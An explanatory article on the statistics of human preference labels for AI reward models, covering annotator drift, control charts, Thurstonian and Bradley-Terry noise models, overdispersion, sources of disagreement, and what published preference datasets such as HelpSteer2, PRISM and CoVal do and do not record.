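*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) used hidden repeats to look for drift. Two of the researchers read 1,000 sentences from papers on language technology, each containing the phrase "rather than", and marked whether its use annoyed them. In each of two batches, 40 sentences from early in an annotator's sequence reappeared later. One annotator gave the same label on 61 of 80 repeats and the other on 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, while the second changed two to "annoying" and none from it. The repeats therefore showed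 little sign of drift within a batch.

However, the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, though it was flat within each batch. The annotator may have become less patient between the two sessions, the second batch may have contained more annoying sentences, or the increase may have been due to chance. The hidden repeats can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because each repeated sentence came back within its own batch. Including 40 sentences from the first batch in the second would have helped.

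### A fixed reference set and a control chart

Including the same reference pairs in every batch helps distinguish changes in the annotators from changes in the items. If choices shift only on the new pairs, the items have probably changed, but if they also shift on the reference pairs, the annotators have probably changed.

Suppose a developer has ten annotators and 100 reference pairs, each with one longer and one shorter response. The developer divides the pairs into ten groups of similar difficulty and hides a different group in each annotator's weekly work. Every annotator moves to the next group the following week. The team judges the whole set every week, but no annotator sees the same reference pair twice in ten weeks. The table gives invented results.

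| Week | Longer response chosen, new pairs | Longer response chosen, reference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 50% | 49% |
| 3 | 53% | 54% |
| 4 | 51% | 49% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% |
| 6 | 64% | 53% |
| 7 | 66% | 58% |
| 8 | 70% | 62% |
| 9 | 73% | 64% |
| 10 | 76% | 68% |

To decide which changes deserve attention, the developer can use a control chart, a tool that factories have used since the 1920s. The average for the reference pairs in the first four weeks, 51%, becomes the centre line. With p for that share and n for the number of pairs, the limits are

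p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.51 ± 3 × 0.05

or 36% and 66%. A stable team would cross them only about three times in a thousand weeks. Many charts also have warning lines at two standard errors, here 41% and 61%, and treat two out of three successive points beyond the same line as a signal.

In week 5 the share of longer responses chosen rises by 12 points on the new pairs and hardly moves on the reference pairs. The developer should look at the items first, because a new model may have joined the comparison and its longer answers may really be better. From week 7 the share starts to rise on the reference pairs too. Weeks 8 and 9 are both above 61%, which triggers the warning in week 9, and week 10 crosses the limit. By then the annotators' judgments have shifted, and that shift accounts for some of the rise on the new pairs.

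Annotators' standards can also shift when the items change. Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some older papers in their second batch because of a 2018 experiment by Levari and colleagues, who found that people widen a category as examples of it become rare. As chatbots improve, annotators may start calling a response "bad" for flaws they would once have ignored. This shift shows up in the labels for the reference pairs because the quality of those pairs stays the same.

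The chart would be of little use with 25 pairs instead of 100, because the limits would be about 30 points either side of the centre and almost nothing would cross them. Four weeks is also a short baseline, so the developer should recalculate the centre line once it has more data from a stable period. For analytic questions, it can chart the share of correct answers in the same way. The developer can also use the same reference pairs to check an AI judge, which doesn't get tired but may change abruptly when its supplier updates the model.

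### When to retrain

A signal on the chart shows that judgements have moved, and the right response depends on the question the annotators were answering.

| What changed | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs only | Different prompts or models | Leave the annotators alone |
| One annotator's answers to analytic questions | A personal change of standard | Review reference examples with them, then retest |
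| All annotators, just after new instructions | A new reading of the task | Clarify the instructions and start a new baseline |
| Annotators' liking, but not that of new users | Too much exposure to similar responses | Rest or replace the annotators |
| Annotators' liking and that of new users | A real change of taste | Keep the new labels and give old ones less weight |

Analytic questions are the simpler case. If annotators used to notice that sixteen minutes is too long for a soft-boiled egg and now miss it, their work has got worse and they need retraining, but the developer should first check that the reference answer is still right. A reference beer goes stale in storage, and a reference text can go out of date, for example when it names a prime minister who has since left office.

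Retraining would be a mistake if the labels are meant to record what people like. An annotator who no longer likes cheerful openings can still do the job, and teaching them to choose such openings again would only make their labels match last year's. The developer needs to know whether users' preferences have changed in the same way. To find out, it can show the reference pairs every few months to a new group of users who have never worked as annotators. If these users still like the cheerful openings, the annotators have seen too many of them.

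Daily users matter too, though, and like annotators they will read the same opening hundreds of times. One annotator in Zamaraeva and colleagues' study reported growing more sensitive to the phrase as the work went on, and the researchers suggest that comparisons of single responses cannot detect a habit that annoys people only through repetition. If so, an experienced annotator's irritation may be an early sign of what regular users will come to feel. To find out, the developer can show the reference pairs to a separate group of daily users and see whether their choices are closer to the new users' or the annotators'.

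## Analysing the votes: noise, disagreement and repeated judgements

Annotators disagree even when their standards are steady. If 100 people split evenly between responses A and B on a form without a "no preference" option, the votes don't show whether they are indifferent or half prefer A and half prefer B. Sensory scientists model how perception varies from one tasting to the next, and have methods for separating that variation from real disagreement between people.

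### Distances measured in noise

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that the same stimulus produces a slightly different sensation each time. Suppose a brewery's old beer averages 5 on a judge's internal scale of bitterness and its new beer averages 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. One glass of the old beer might register as 4.0 and the next as 5.5.

The distance between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation, is d-prime, written d′. Here it is 1. A judge who has to say which of two glasses is more bitter picks the one that gives the stronger sensation. The difference between the two sensations averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, so

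P(new beer chosen) = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its average. With a d′ of 1, the judge picks the new beer 76% of the time. Bi and Kuesten (2025), in *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods*, describe a d′ between 0.5 and 1 as a small difference that not all judges will consistently detect, and one between 1 and 2 as moderate.

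The same judge does much worse in a triangle test. Suppose the two glasses of old beer register as 4.0 and 5.5 and the glass of new beer as 5.8. If the brewery asks which glass is the most bitter, the judge correctly picks the new beer. If it asks which glass is the odd one out, the judge wrongly picks the glass at 4.0, because 5.5 and 5.8 are close together. *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR* explains that judges who know which attribute to attend to can look for the strongest sensation, while those who don't have to compare distances, which is a weaker strategy.

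In Bi and Kuesten's worked examples, a d′ of about 1 corresponds to 76 correct answers out of 100 in a paired choice, 64 when judges pick the strongest of three glasses, and 42 in a triangle test. The next table extends the comparison to other values of d′ and adds the Bradley-Terry model, with its scores scaled to match at a d′ of 1.

| d′ | Paired choice, Thurstone | Paired choice, Bradley-Terry | Triangle test |
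|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 64% | 36% |
| 1 | 76% | 76% | 42% |
| 2 | 92% | 91% | 60% |
| 3 | 98% | 97% | 78% |

The weaker strategy requires many more tests. Christensen calculates that for an 80% chance of detecting a d′ of 0.9, a laboratory needs 297 triangle tests but fewer than 30 paired choices. However, it can use paired choices only if it already knows that the beers differ in bitterness.

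Agreement rates also depend on the format of the task. Suppose one response is better than its rivals by a d′ of 1 and the rivals are equally good. When two annotators compare it with a single rival, each picks it 76% of the time, and they agree with each other 64% of the time. If they have to pick the best of four responses, each picks it 55% of the time, and they agree 37% of the time. The annotators are equally perceptive in both tasks, so a developer shouldn't take the lower agreement rate as evidence of worse annotators.

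Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model differ only in the shape of the noise, which is normal in Thurstone's and logistic in Bradley-Terry. Bradley reports that they give very similar results in practice. This is because they differ noticeably only on lopsided pairs, as the table shows. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, fitted both kinds of model to comparisons of five typewriter ribbons and got similar estimates once he had put them on the same scale. For the egg responses, a Bradley-Terry score difference of 1.10 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95.

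A reward model's scores are thus distances in units of the annotators' noise. If careless work doubled the standard deviation of their impressions, a d′ of 1 would fall to 0.5, halving the score difference even though neither response had changed. The better response would then win 64% of the time instead of 76%.

The simple formula works only if the products differ along one dimension and each has the same amount of noise. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Estimating Thurstonian Discriminal Distances* (2020) covers only this case. Two beers that differ only in bitterness may come close to meeting these conditions, but two AI responses probably don't.

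### Two meanings of an even split

Suppose 100 people judge the same pair of responses twice, and half the votes go to each response both times.

| | A both times | One vote each | B both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Two firm camps | 50 | 0 | 50 |

When asked again, half of the indifferent people switch because they choose at random, while people with firm tastes never switch. The first round of votes is 50 to 50 in both cases, and recruiting another 100 people would produce the same split. To tell the two cases apart using votes on this pair, the developer has to ask the same people more than once.

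Bradley and Terry's pork tasters each judged every pair of diets repeatedly, so Bradley could test separately for an overall preference and for disagreement between tasters. The statistic for an overall preference is about 1.1, which chance would exceed more than half the time. The statistic for disagreement is 8.5, which chance would exceed only about 1.4% of the time. If each judgement had come from a different person, the same choices would have looked like weak preferences.

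Market researchers also repeat comparisons with larger groups. Moody, a statistician at Burke Marketing Research, gives the example of 250 people who tasted two recipes for oatmeal and preferred A by 55% to 45%. When they tasted the pair again later in the interview, 40 switched from A to B and 40 from B to A. People who cannot tell the recipes apart should switch about half the time, so 80 switches imply that about 160 people could not tell them apart. The other 90 preferred A by about 57 to 33.

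The estimate depends on a rough assumption. Moody warns that some people may deliberately pick the other product the second time to even things up, which would make the estimate too high. Annotators may instead remember and repeat their first choice, which would make it too low. The calculation also assumes that people either always guess or always know, which Christensen considers almost never realistic. Many people will have a weak preference that they express perhaps 70% of the time.

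Moody recommends discarding the 80 people who switched before testing for a preference. The remaining 170 favour A by 97 to 73, which is 1.84 standard errors from an even split. The first round alone, at 137 to 113, is only 1.52. The gain comes from asking everyone twice, not from removing inconsistent people. Each person who switched gave one vote to each recipe, so their votes cancel out. A test that kept all 500 answers and allowed for the link between each person's two answers would also give 1.84. A developer can therefore keep inconsistent annotators' labels when testing for a preference, as long as they record who gave each label and use that in the analysis.

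### How many independent votes?

The 500 oatmeal answers contain less information than answers from 500 different people, because someone who loves recipe A tends to choose it twice. As a result, judges' totals vary more than they would if everyone had the same chance of choosing A, which statisticians call overdispersion.

The beta-binomial model describes this variation. It gives each judge their own probability of choosing A and assumes that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If the average probability is p and each judge answers n times, the variance of a judge's total is

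n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same judge. It is 0 for the indifferent group in the table above and 1 for the two firm camps. Dividing the number of answers by the term in square brackets gives the effective sample size, the same correction that the example of stressed annotators working in groups used.

In the oatmeal test, 68% of people gave the same answer twice. If everyone had the same 55% chance of choosing A, about 50.5% would have done so. The correlation is therefore

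ρ = (0.68 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.35

and the effective sample size is 500 / (1 + 0.35), or about 370. Across the studies in Moody's database, 250 people tested twice were on average worth about 375 tested once, which is close to this figure. Asking everyone again was useful, but the same number of tastings by new people would have been worth 500.

The loss grows quickly when a few annotators do much of the work. Suppose 20 annotators each compare 50 pairs of responses from an old and a new model, and the new model wins 550 of the 1,000 comparisons. Ordinary arithmetic puts that 3.2 standard errors from an even split. With a ρ of only 0.1, the effective sample size is

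1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 169

and the result is only 1.3 standard errors from an even split, which is weak evidence. A ρ of 0.1 does not require extreme annotators. It means that their individual chances of choosing the new model have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points around the average.

Overdispersion can come from differences in ability as well as in taste. *Sensory difference tests overdispersion and warm up* found significant overdispersion in the combined results of more and less sensitive tasters. After a warm-up improved the less sensitive group's performance, the combined results no longer showed significant overdispersion.

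To make this correction, a developer needs to know who gave each label. Agresti points out that treating one person's answers as independent can still give sound estimates of the scores, but the standard errors will be wrong. He could not check for dependence in the typewriter data, where the same 30 secretaries compared every pair of ribbons, because only the totals had survived.

### Disagreement about AI responses

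*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed two preference datasets with several people's judgements on each pair of responses. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five people gave each response a separate score from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between the scores as a preference. Among pairs on which at least one annotator had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

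These figures do not show that HelpSteer2's annotators had more similar tastes, because separate scores tend to produce more ties than direct comparisons, as they did with the potato chips. The figures also depend on the number of votes, because each additional annotator makes it more likely that someone will disagree.

Zhang and colleagues read 50 divided pairs from each dataset and assigned each one or more causes.

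| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements between annotators reflect individual preferences instead of mistakes. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and one response took 356 words to answer while the other took 53. In another, a user wanted a recipe for refried beans in the style of the poem "Jabberwocky", and annotators preferred different verses.

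They are probably right that many do, but the evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests. The researchers inferred the causes from the text, and their own agreement on the causes was only moderate. Four people with identical tastes would also disagree quite often. If each of them picked the better response 90% of the time, at least one would dissent on

1 − (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) = 34%

of pairs. A long response and a short one may divide people because they have firm views about length, or because they find both acceptable and choose almost at random. Without a second judgement from the same person, a divided vote on one pair can't separate these explanations. The clearest sign of opposing tastes is that annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

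Ordinary reward models did not detect which pairs divided people. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models and tested whether small score differences identified these pairs. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training on every vote instead of the majority verdict did not help, because it also made the models less confident about pairs on which people agreed and pairs that most people called a tie. An AI judge also failed to distinguish the divided pairs on MultiPref, naming a winner in 74% of them and in 73% of pairs on which people agreed.

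The researchers' alternative is close to Thurstone's model, but the amount of noise can differ between responses. It predicts an average reward μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. If people judge the two responses independently, the difference in reward has average μA − μB and variance σA² + σB². A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, and one of 1.5 or more as a strong preference.

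Suppose A's average reward is one point higher than B's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 24% of people will strongly prefer A and almost nobody will strongly prefer B. If both are 2, it predicts 43% for A and 19% for B. These two cases cannot be told apart if each response has only a single score.

In tests, this method picked the majority's choice about as accurately as the ordinary models and scored 0.58 to 0.62 at finding pairs that divided annotators. A related method that predicts the full distribution of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.65. These predictions are better than chance but not reliable enough to replace asking several people, though a developer could use them to choose which pairs to send to more annotators.

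### What divides the consumers

When consumers disagree about products, food companies can use preference mapping to find out which qualities divide them. A panel of trained judges describes each product, and a panel of consumers says how much they like it. An analyst then groups consumers with similar patterns of liking and uses regression to estimate how each group's liking changes with the attributes the judges described.

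The grouping is important because opposite tastes can cancel out. Suppose one more point of detail on a trained panel's scale raises liking by 0.8 among 60% of a chatbot's users and lowers it by 0.9 among the rest. The average effect is

0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.12

so a developer who analysed all the users together would conclude that detail hardly matters, when nearly everyone cares about it.

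Preference mapping can start from either panel's data. External mapping starts with the descriptive data. *Drivers-of-Liking (DOL) for Boiled Milk among Women of Reproductive Age and Children*, a study by researchers in Ghana, mapped six milks this way, placing similar ones close together, and then laid the liking scores of consumer groups over the map. Internal mapping starts with the liking scores and adds the descriptions afterwards. *Sensory perception and consumer acceptance of commercial and salt-reduced potato crisps* used an internal map to compare three groups of consumers.

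| Share of consumers | Liking rose with | Liking fell with |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | Saltiness, potato flavour, greasiness | Sweetness, flavour of reconstituted potato |
| 46% | Crispiness | – |
| 31% | – | Oily smell, golden colour, dark edges, earthy flavour |

A manufacturer that cut the salt would therefore risk losing the first group and would probably affect the others less. However, these are correlations across products, so if the saltiest crisps were also the greasiest, the map cannot show which quality people liked.

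Small sets of products make the problem worse. In the bean study described earlier, Byarugaba and colleagues found that one group of consumers liked brown, coarse sauces and disliked lumpy, salty ones, but the attributes were not significantly related to liking in the other two groups. With five sauces and 14 descriptive terms, many attributes will be correlated by chance. A preference map is therefore a good source of ideas for the next recipe, which the company still has to make and test.

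### Reward models built from attributes

A developer can build a reward model on the same plan. Trained annotators rate the accuracy, clarity and length of each response, and a model learns to predict these ratings. A regression on users' choices then sets the weights in a formula such as

score = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × clarity + w₃ × length

The developer can see why a response scored well and reduce the weight on length if users seem to reward padding. But the ratings are expensive, and the developer has to choose the attributes in advance. If annotators also respond to flattery but nobody listed it as an attribute, the formula has no separate weight for it.

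Newer methods extract the attributes from the responses. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents its input with a few active features, reduces each difference to about four features out of 32. A language model writes a description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on examples. A logistic regression then estimates how each feature affects a response's chance of being chosen over another of equal length.

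The procedure resembles preference mapping, but uses software instead of a trained panel. Across seven datasets, the features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as an ordinary reward model did. The preferences they revealed differed between datasets.

| Source of the votes | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
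| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Community Alignment, a dataset about values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 points |

A developer who combined the Arena votes with Anthropic's data would train on partly contradictory preferences about refusing. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 Arena pairs in which this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its other abilities did not suffer. Reversing the labels may be the right policy for a chatbot, but the reversed labels record the developer's decision rather than the preferences of Arena's users.

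The sustainability result shows how easily such a table can mislead. Most annotators in that dataset described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model might still learn to penalise the topic when a user wants to know about it.

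These methods also can't reveal a preference about something that never varies. If both responses in every pair are polite, the votes can't show how people feel about rudeness, just as a test of equally salty crisps can't show whether people like salt. Movva and colleagues therefore suggest checking how the responses differ before paying anyone to label them. The features they use are unlikely to capture factual correctness, and their analysis left out questions with one right answer.

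Other researchers have put such features inside the reward model itself. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports one feature for ethical considerations and another for calculation and programming, both associated with responses that people prefer. *SparseRM* (2025) lists the ten most prominent features behind a model's judgements of truthfulness, and links only four, including one for jokes and pranks, directly to whether a statement is correct. A readable label is a starting point for checking a feature, but it does not fully explain the score.

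Extracted features can also separate taste from indifference without repeating any pair. The Community Alignment data include annotator IDs, so Movva and colleagues could estimate each person's preferences from their choices across many different pairs. Annotators preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Someone who keeps choosing paragraphs across unrelated topics probably likes them, since an indifferent annotator would choose a mix of both. Because each pair is new, annotators also have no earlier answer to remember.

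### One label per pair or several

Stone's rule that analytic judges repeat their assessments makes sense for a brewery comparing two beers, because the brewery wants to know about that one pair and can learn more only by collecting more judgements of it. A reward model, however, needs examples from many prompts, and each repeated label takes the place of a label on a new prompt.

Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 labels, and annotators pick the better response 75% of the time. The developer could label 3,000 pairs once each, or label 1,000 pairs three times each and take the majority vote, which would be right 84% of the time. The second option gives more accurate labels but covers a third as many pairs.

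The effective sample size formula helps to compare the plans if each pair, instead of each annotator, now counts as a group. Two people who each pick the better response 75% of the time agree on 62.5% of pairs. If the better response is equally likely to be A or B, chance agreement is 50%, so

ρ = (0.625 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

For estimating an average across prompts, such as how often people prefer lists, the 3,000 labels on 1,000 pairs are worth

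3,000 / (1 + 2 × 0.25) = 2,000

labels on separate pairs. Single labels are therefore more efficient when new pairs are cheap. If producing a pair costs as much as labelling it once, the two plans give equal value for money. If it costs more, as it may when an expert has to write the prompt, three labels per pair are the better purchase. The calculation says nothing about how well a neural network learns from noisy labels, so a developer still has to test both plans.

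In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, how the votes were combined made little difference to accuracy. A Bradley-Terry model trained on majority verdicts chose the preferred response 66.3% of the time on MultiPref and 68.3% on HelpSteer2, compared with 64.8% and 67.8% for one trained on every vote. Both models used the same pairs and the same votes, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether the money would have been better spent on more pairs. To find out, a developer could collect 20,000 labels on 20,000 pairs and another 20,000 on 5,000 pairs with four votes each, then test the resulting reward models on the same new pairs.

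Even if single labels win that test, they have a serious drawback, because you can't tell from them how noisy they are. Suppose a new model wins 60% of 10,000 pairs, each labelled once. People may prefer its response by 60 to 40 on every prompt, or they may all prefer it on 60% of prompts and all reject it on the rest. In the first case a perfect reward model could predict only 60% of the labels, while in the second it could predict all of them. A developer whose reward model is 60% accurate couldn't tell whether to try to improve it.

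The developer can get most of both benefits by repeating a small random sample. With 10,000 labels, it could have annotators judge 9,000 pairs once and another 250 pairs four times, twice by each of two people. This covers 9,250 pairs instead of 10,000. The repeats by one person show how stable individual choices are, and the comparison between people shows how much they disagree beyond that. With 250 pairs, the share on which two people agree would have a standard error of about three percentage points, which is precise enough to judge the reward model's accuracy but not to find out which prompts divide people.

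## What published preference datasets record and leave out

To find out how stable an annotator's choices are, or whether someone always clicks on the left, a researcher needs to know who judged each pair, where the responses appeared and when the judgement took place, as well as which response won. AI companies rarely publish the comparisons they use to train their main models, but some companies and universities have released separate datasets and explained how they collected them.

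### Eight collections of judgements

Anthropic released the oldest of the eight, HH-RLHF, in 2022. It contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). The same paper introduces Community Alignment, for which Meta asked 3,603 people in five countries to pick the best of four responses. For PRISM, 1,396 people wrote prompts, often about their values or something controversial, and rated the answers with a slider (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*).

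NVIDIA published two of the datasets. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), Scale AI sent each pair of responses to three to five people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang and colleagues) extended the method to code, science and 13 languages other than English.

The remaining three cover narrower tasks. OpenAI's CoVal, which the company documents on Hugging Face, contains rankings of four answers to contested questions, such as whether people should stop eating beef. *PrivacyAlign* covers how AI agents handle private information. Arena Webdev Preferences, from *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), contains 6,858 votes by Arena users, each between two websites that AI agents built at the user's request.

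In the table, "not stated" means the published account of the collection procedure doesn't mention the control, while "no" means the dataset lacks it. A dash means the question is left open.

| Dataset | Who judged, and their training | Judges per pair | Order randomised and recorded | Response options and ties | Identical pairs | Hidden repeats | Annotator identifiers | Time or place in session |
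|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 crowdworkers, chosen mainly for how much they produced | 1 | – | No tie option | – | – | No | – |
| PRISM | 1,396 online workers; short introduction to language models | 1 | Randomising not stated; screen position not recorded | Slider from 1 to 100; random winner if tied | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | End time and length of each conversation |
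| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI's annotators; guidelines with examples | 3–5 | Randomising not stated; position recorded | Six grades or "neither is valid"; no tie option; averages of zero dropped | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 annotators; specialists for some subjects | 3–5 | Randomising not stated; position recorded | As above, but averages of zero published | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
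| Community Alignment | 3,603 annotators; ten training tasks with attention tests | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Not stated | Best of four; ties not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| CoVal | 1,012 online workers; quiz with corrections | About 17 | Randomised once per prompt; letter recorded | Ranking of four; ties allowed and kept | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | No |
| *PrivacyAlign* | 599 graduates with good work records | – | – | One response or a tie | – | – | – | Warning if saved within 90 seconds |
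| Arena Webdev Preferences | The Arena users who wrote the prompts | 1 | – | Ties removed | Nearly identical pairs removed | – | – | Only votes after 1 to 10 minutes kept |

### Filters, reasons and ties

The most common controls affect who may judge and which labels are kept. Several projects set entry requirements for annotators, and five of the eight collect written reasons for at least some choices, although Wu's experiment suggests that a plausible reason is weak evidence for the label it accompanies. *PrivacyAlign* shows annotators an AI's comparison of the two responses after they have answered, then lets them change their answers. This can correct an oversight, but a researcher needs both the first and the final answer to see how often annotators changed their answers after seeing the comparison.

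NVIDIA also filters the labels, and its figures show how filtering can make an agreement score misleadingly high. Annotators graded each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar grades for each pair. They dropped the pair if those three still spanned more than two points, or if their average rounded to zero. Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw grades to 0.878 for the pairs that remained.

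Random answers would also look good after this treatment. Suppose three people each pick one of the six grades at random. The filter keeps only the pairs on which all three happen to favour the same response, which is one pair in four. If the six grades count as equal steps, the average squared difference between two people's grades is 1.33 on the same pair and 5.83 on different pairs, so

κ = 1 − 1.33/5.83 = 0.77

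even though nobody read anything. NVIDIA's annotators were clearly not guessing, because their raw agreement was well above zero and the filter kept about 70% of pairs instead of 25%. Those two figures are better evidence of careful judging than the 0.878.

The filter also removes pairs where annotators disagreed about which response was better. If two annotators call the first response slightly better and one calls the second slightly better, the average rounds to zero. Such pairs made up 22% of those left after the first step. HelpSteer3-Preference includes them in the published data, though NVIDIA did not use them to train its reward models.

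Wang and colleagues left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for differences. If annotators still found two responses otherwise equal, a written rule required them to prefer the shorter one. A reward model trained on these labels will therefore learn some preference for brevity that comes from the instructions rather than the annotators' judgement.

Other projects handled ties differently. An older public set of Arena votes has separate labels for "tie" and "tie (both bad)", and *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) keeps all four answers in its analysis of 32,980 of those votes. PRISM marks a random response as the winner when two share the top score, but it also publishes the scores, so a researcher can find the ties and undo the random choice. Kirk and colleagues used a tie threshold of five points when they ranked models. In *PrivacyAlign*, annotators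 who choose a tie get a warning if they have marked different leaks or omissions in the two responses. They can dismiss the warning, but someone who thinks a small leak is as bad as a small omission may feel pushed to name a winner.

### Positions without names, names without positions

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of pairs and the first won 36.5%. Excluding ties, the second won 53.3%, more than five standard errors from an even split. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have supplied the second response more often, or that annotators may have favoured the response they read last. The separate helpfulness scores also favour the second response, which fits either explanation. Randomizing the order of the responses would have ruled out the explanation based on stronger models.

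In HelpSteer3-Preference, the coding pairs have an average grade of −0.128, which favours the first response, while the other three groups of pairs slightly favour the second. These differences nearly cancel, giving an overall average of −0.003, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of low position bias. The coding average is small, but with 8,857 pairs it is about six standard errors from zero. The cause could again be the annotators or the placement of the models.

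OpenAI randomised the order of responses in CoVal, but it assigned the letters A to D only once for each prompt. If everyone who judged a prompt saw the same order, nobody can separate the advantage of being first from the quality of the first response for that prompt. The effect should average out across the 1,078 prompts.

Checking individuals is harder, because it requires both the annotator's identity and the position of the responses.

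- HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference give positions, but their papers don't mention annotator identifiers.
- PRISM has identifiers, but its response numbers are random and do not match the positions on the screen.
- Community Alignment has identifiers and a median of 67 choices per person, enough to catch someone who picks the first of four responses 45% of the time. However, Zhang and colleagues do not say in what order the responses appeared.
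- CoVal has both, but only about 18 rankings per person. Among 1,012 annotators without any bias, about 20 would put response A first at least nine times out of 18 by chance.

Arena voters are even harder to check individually. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) uses a sample of 16,038 Arena pairs from 6,120 people, an average of fewer than three votes each. Arena relies instead on collecting many votes and on hiding the models' names until people have voted (*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, 2024), much as a laboratory puts random codes on its cups. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 240,000 votes in the first months and good agreement with expert raters.

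### Who could check for fatigue or drift?

PRISM comes closest to allowing a check for fatigue. It gives the end time and length of every conversation, so a researcher could put each person's conversations in order and test whether later ratings were quicker or more alike. Participants held about six conversations each, averaging nine minutes. But no response has a known correct score, and participants chose a new topic each time, so a change in ratings might come from the topic rather than tiredness. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study of personalised chatbots, uses PRISM because few datasets have the features such research requires, including detailed profiles of the raters.

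CoVal's published fields do not include time or task order, although its payment scheme gave people a reason to hurry. After an initial set of five tasks, OpenAI offered annotators $30 for each of up to 15 more, plus $90 if they finished all 15 within seven days. At the median of 22 minutes per task, those 15 tasks would take five and a half hours. OpenAI limited session length to manage fatigue, but outsiders cannot tell whether people rushed the last few tasks on the seventh day.

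Some projects measure time only to enforce a limit. *PrivacyAlign*'s warning at 90 seconds and Arena's one-minute minimum should catch people who click without reading, but they will miss a tired annotator who works slowly. Arena's ten-minute maximum excludes people who left the page open, and perhaps also those who tested the websites most thoroughly.

A daily limit does not necessarily prevent fatigue either. *Modeling human preference*, by the data supplier Toloka, describes a project that limited each annotator to 30 tasks a day to keep the most active people from dominating the data. A task took 10 to 15 minutes on average, so someone who reached the limit would have worked for five to seven and a half hours.

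Drift is even harder to detect, because the same reference items must be labeled on different dates. Meta collected Community Alignment in two waves, in April–May and September–October 2025. The second wave targeted groups under-represented in the first, so a change between the waves could reflect different annotators rather than changed standards.

None of the five datasets with the fullest accounts reports any identical pairs or planned hidden repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues could study inconsistency in PRISM only because some participants happened to have nearly identical exchanges more than once. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM participants also rated two responses from the same model, which produced about 19,000 same-model pairs. These were collected for another purpose, but a researcher could use them as a substitute for identical pairs, to see how often people give different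 scores when neither response comes from a better model. For Arena Webdev Preferences, the creators removed pairs that differed in fewer than 5% of their characters, including some that a food laboratory would have added on purpose.

### Community Alignment from recruitment to audit

Zhang and colleagues give the fullest account of how a project trained and checked its annotators. Meta recruited them through a data-labelling platform, which paid $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. Under the instructions, annotators had to judge purely by what they themselves liked and ignore what they thought the company or other people might value.

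Every annotator first completed ten training tasks like the real ones. In training, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests, in which only one of the four responses was relevant. For example, if the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, the irrelevant responses might be a recipe, a joke and text about booking a cruise. Meta removed anyone who failed two or more tests. Annotators also explained their choices, and auditors rated a sample of the explanations as low, medium or high quality.

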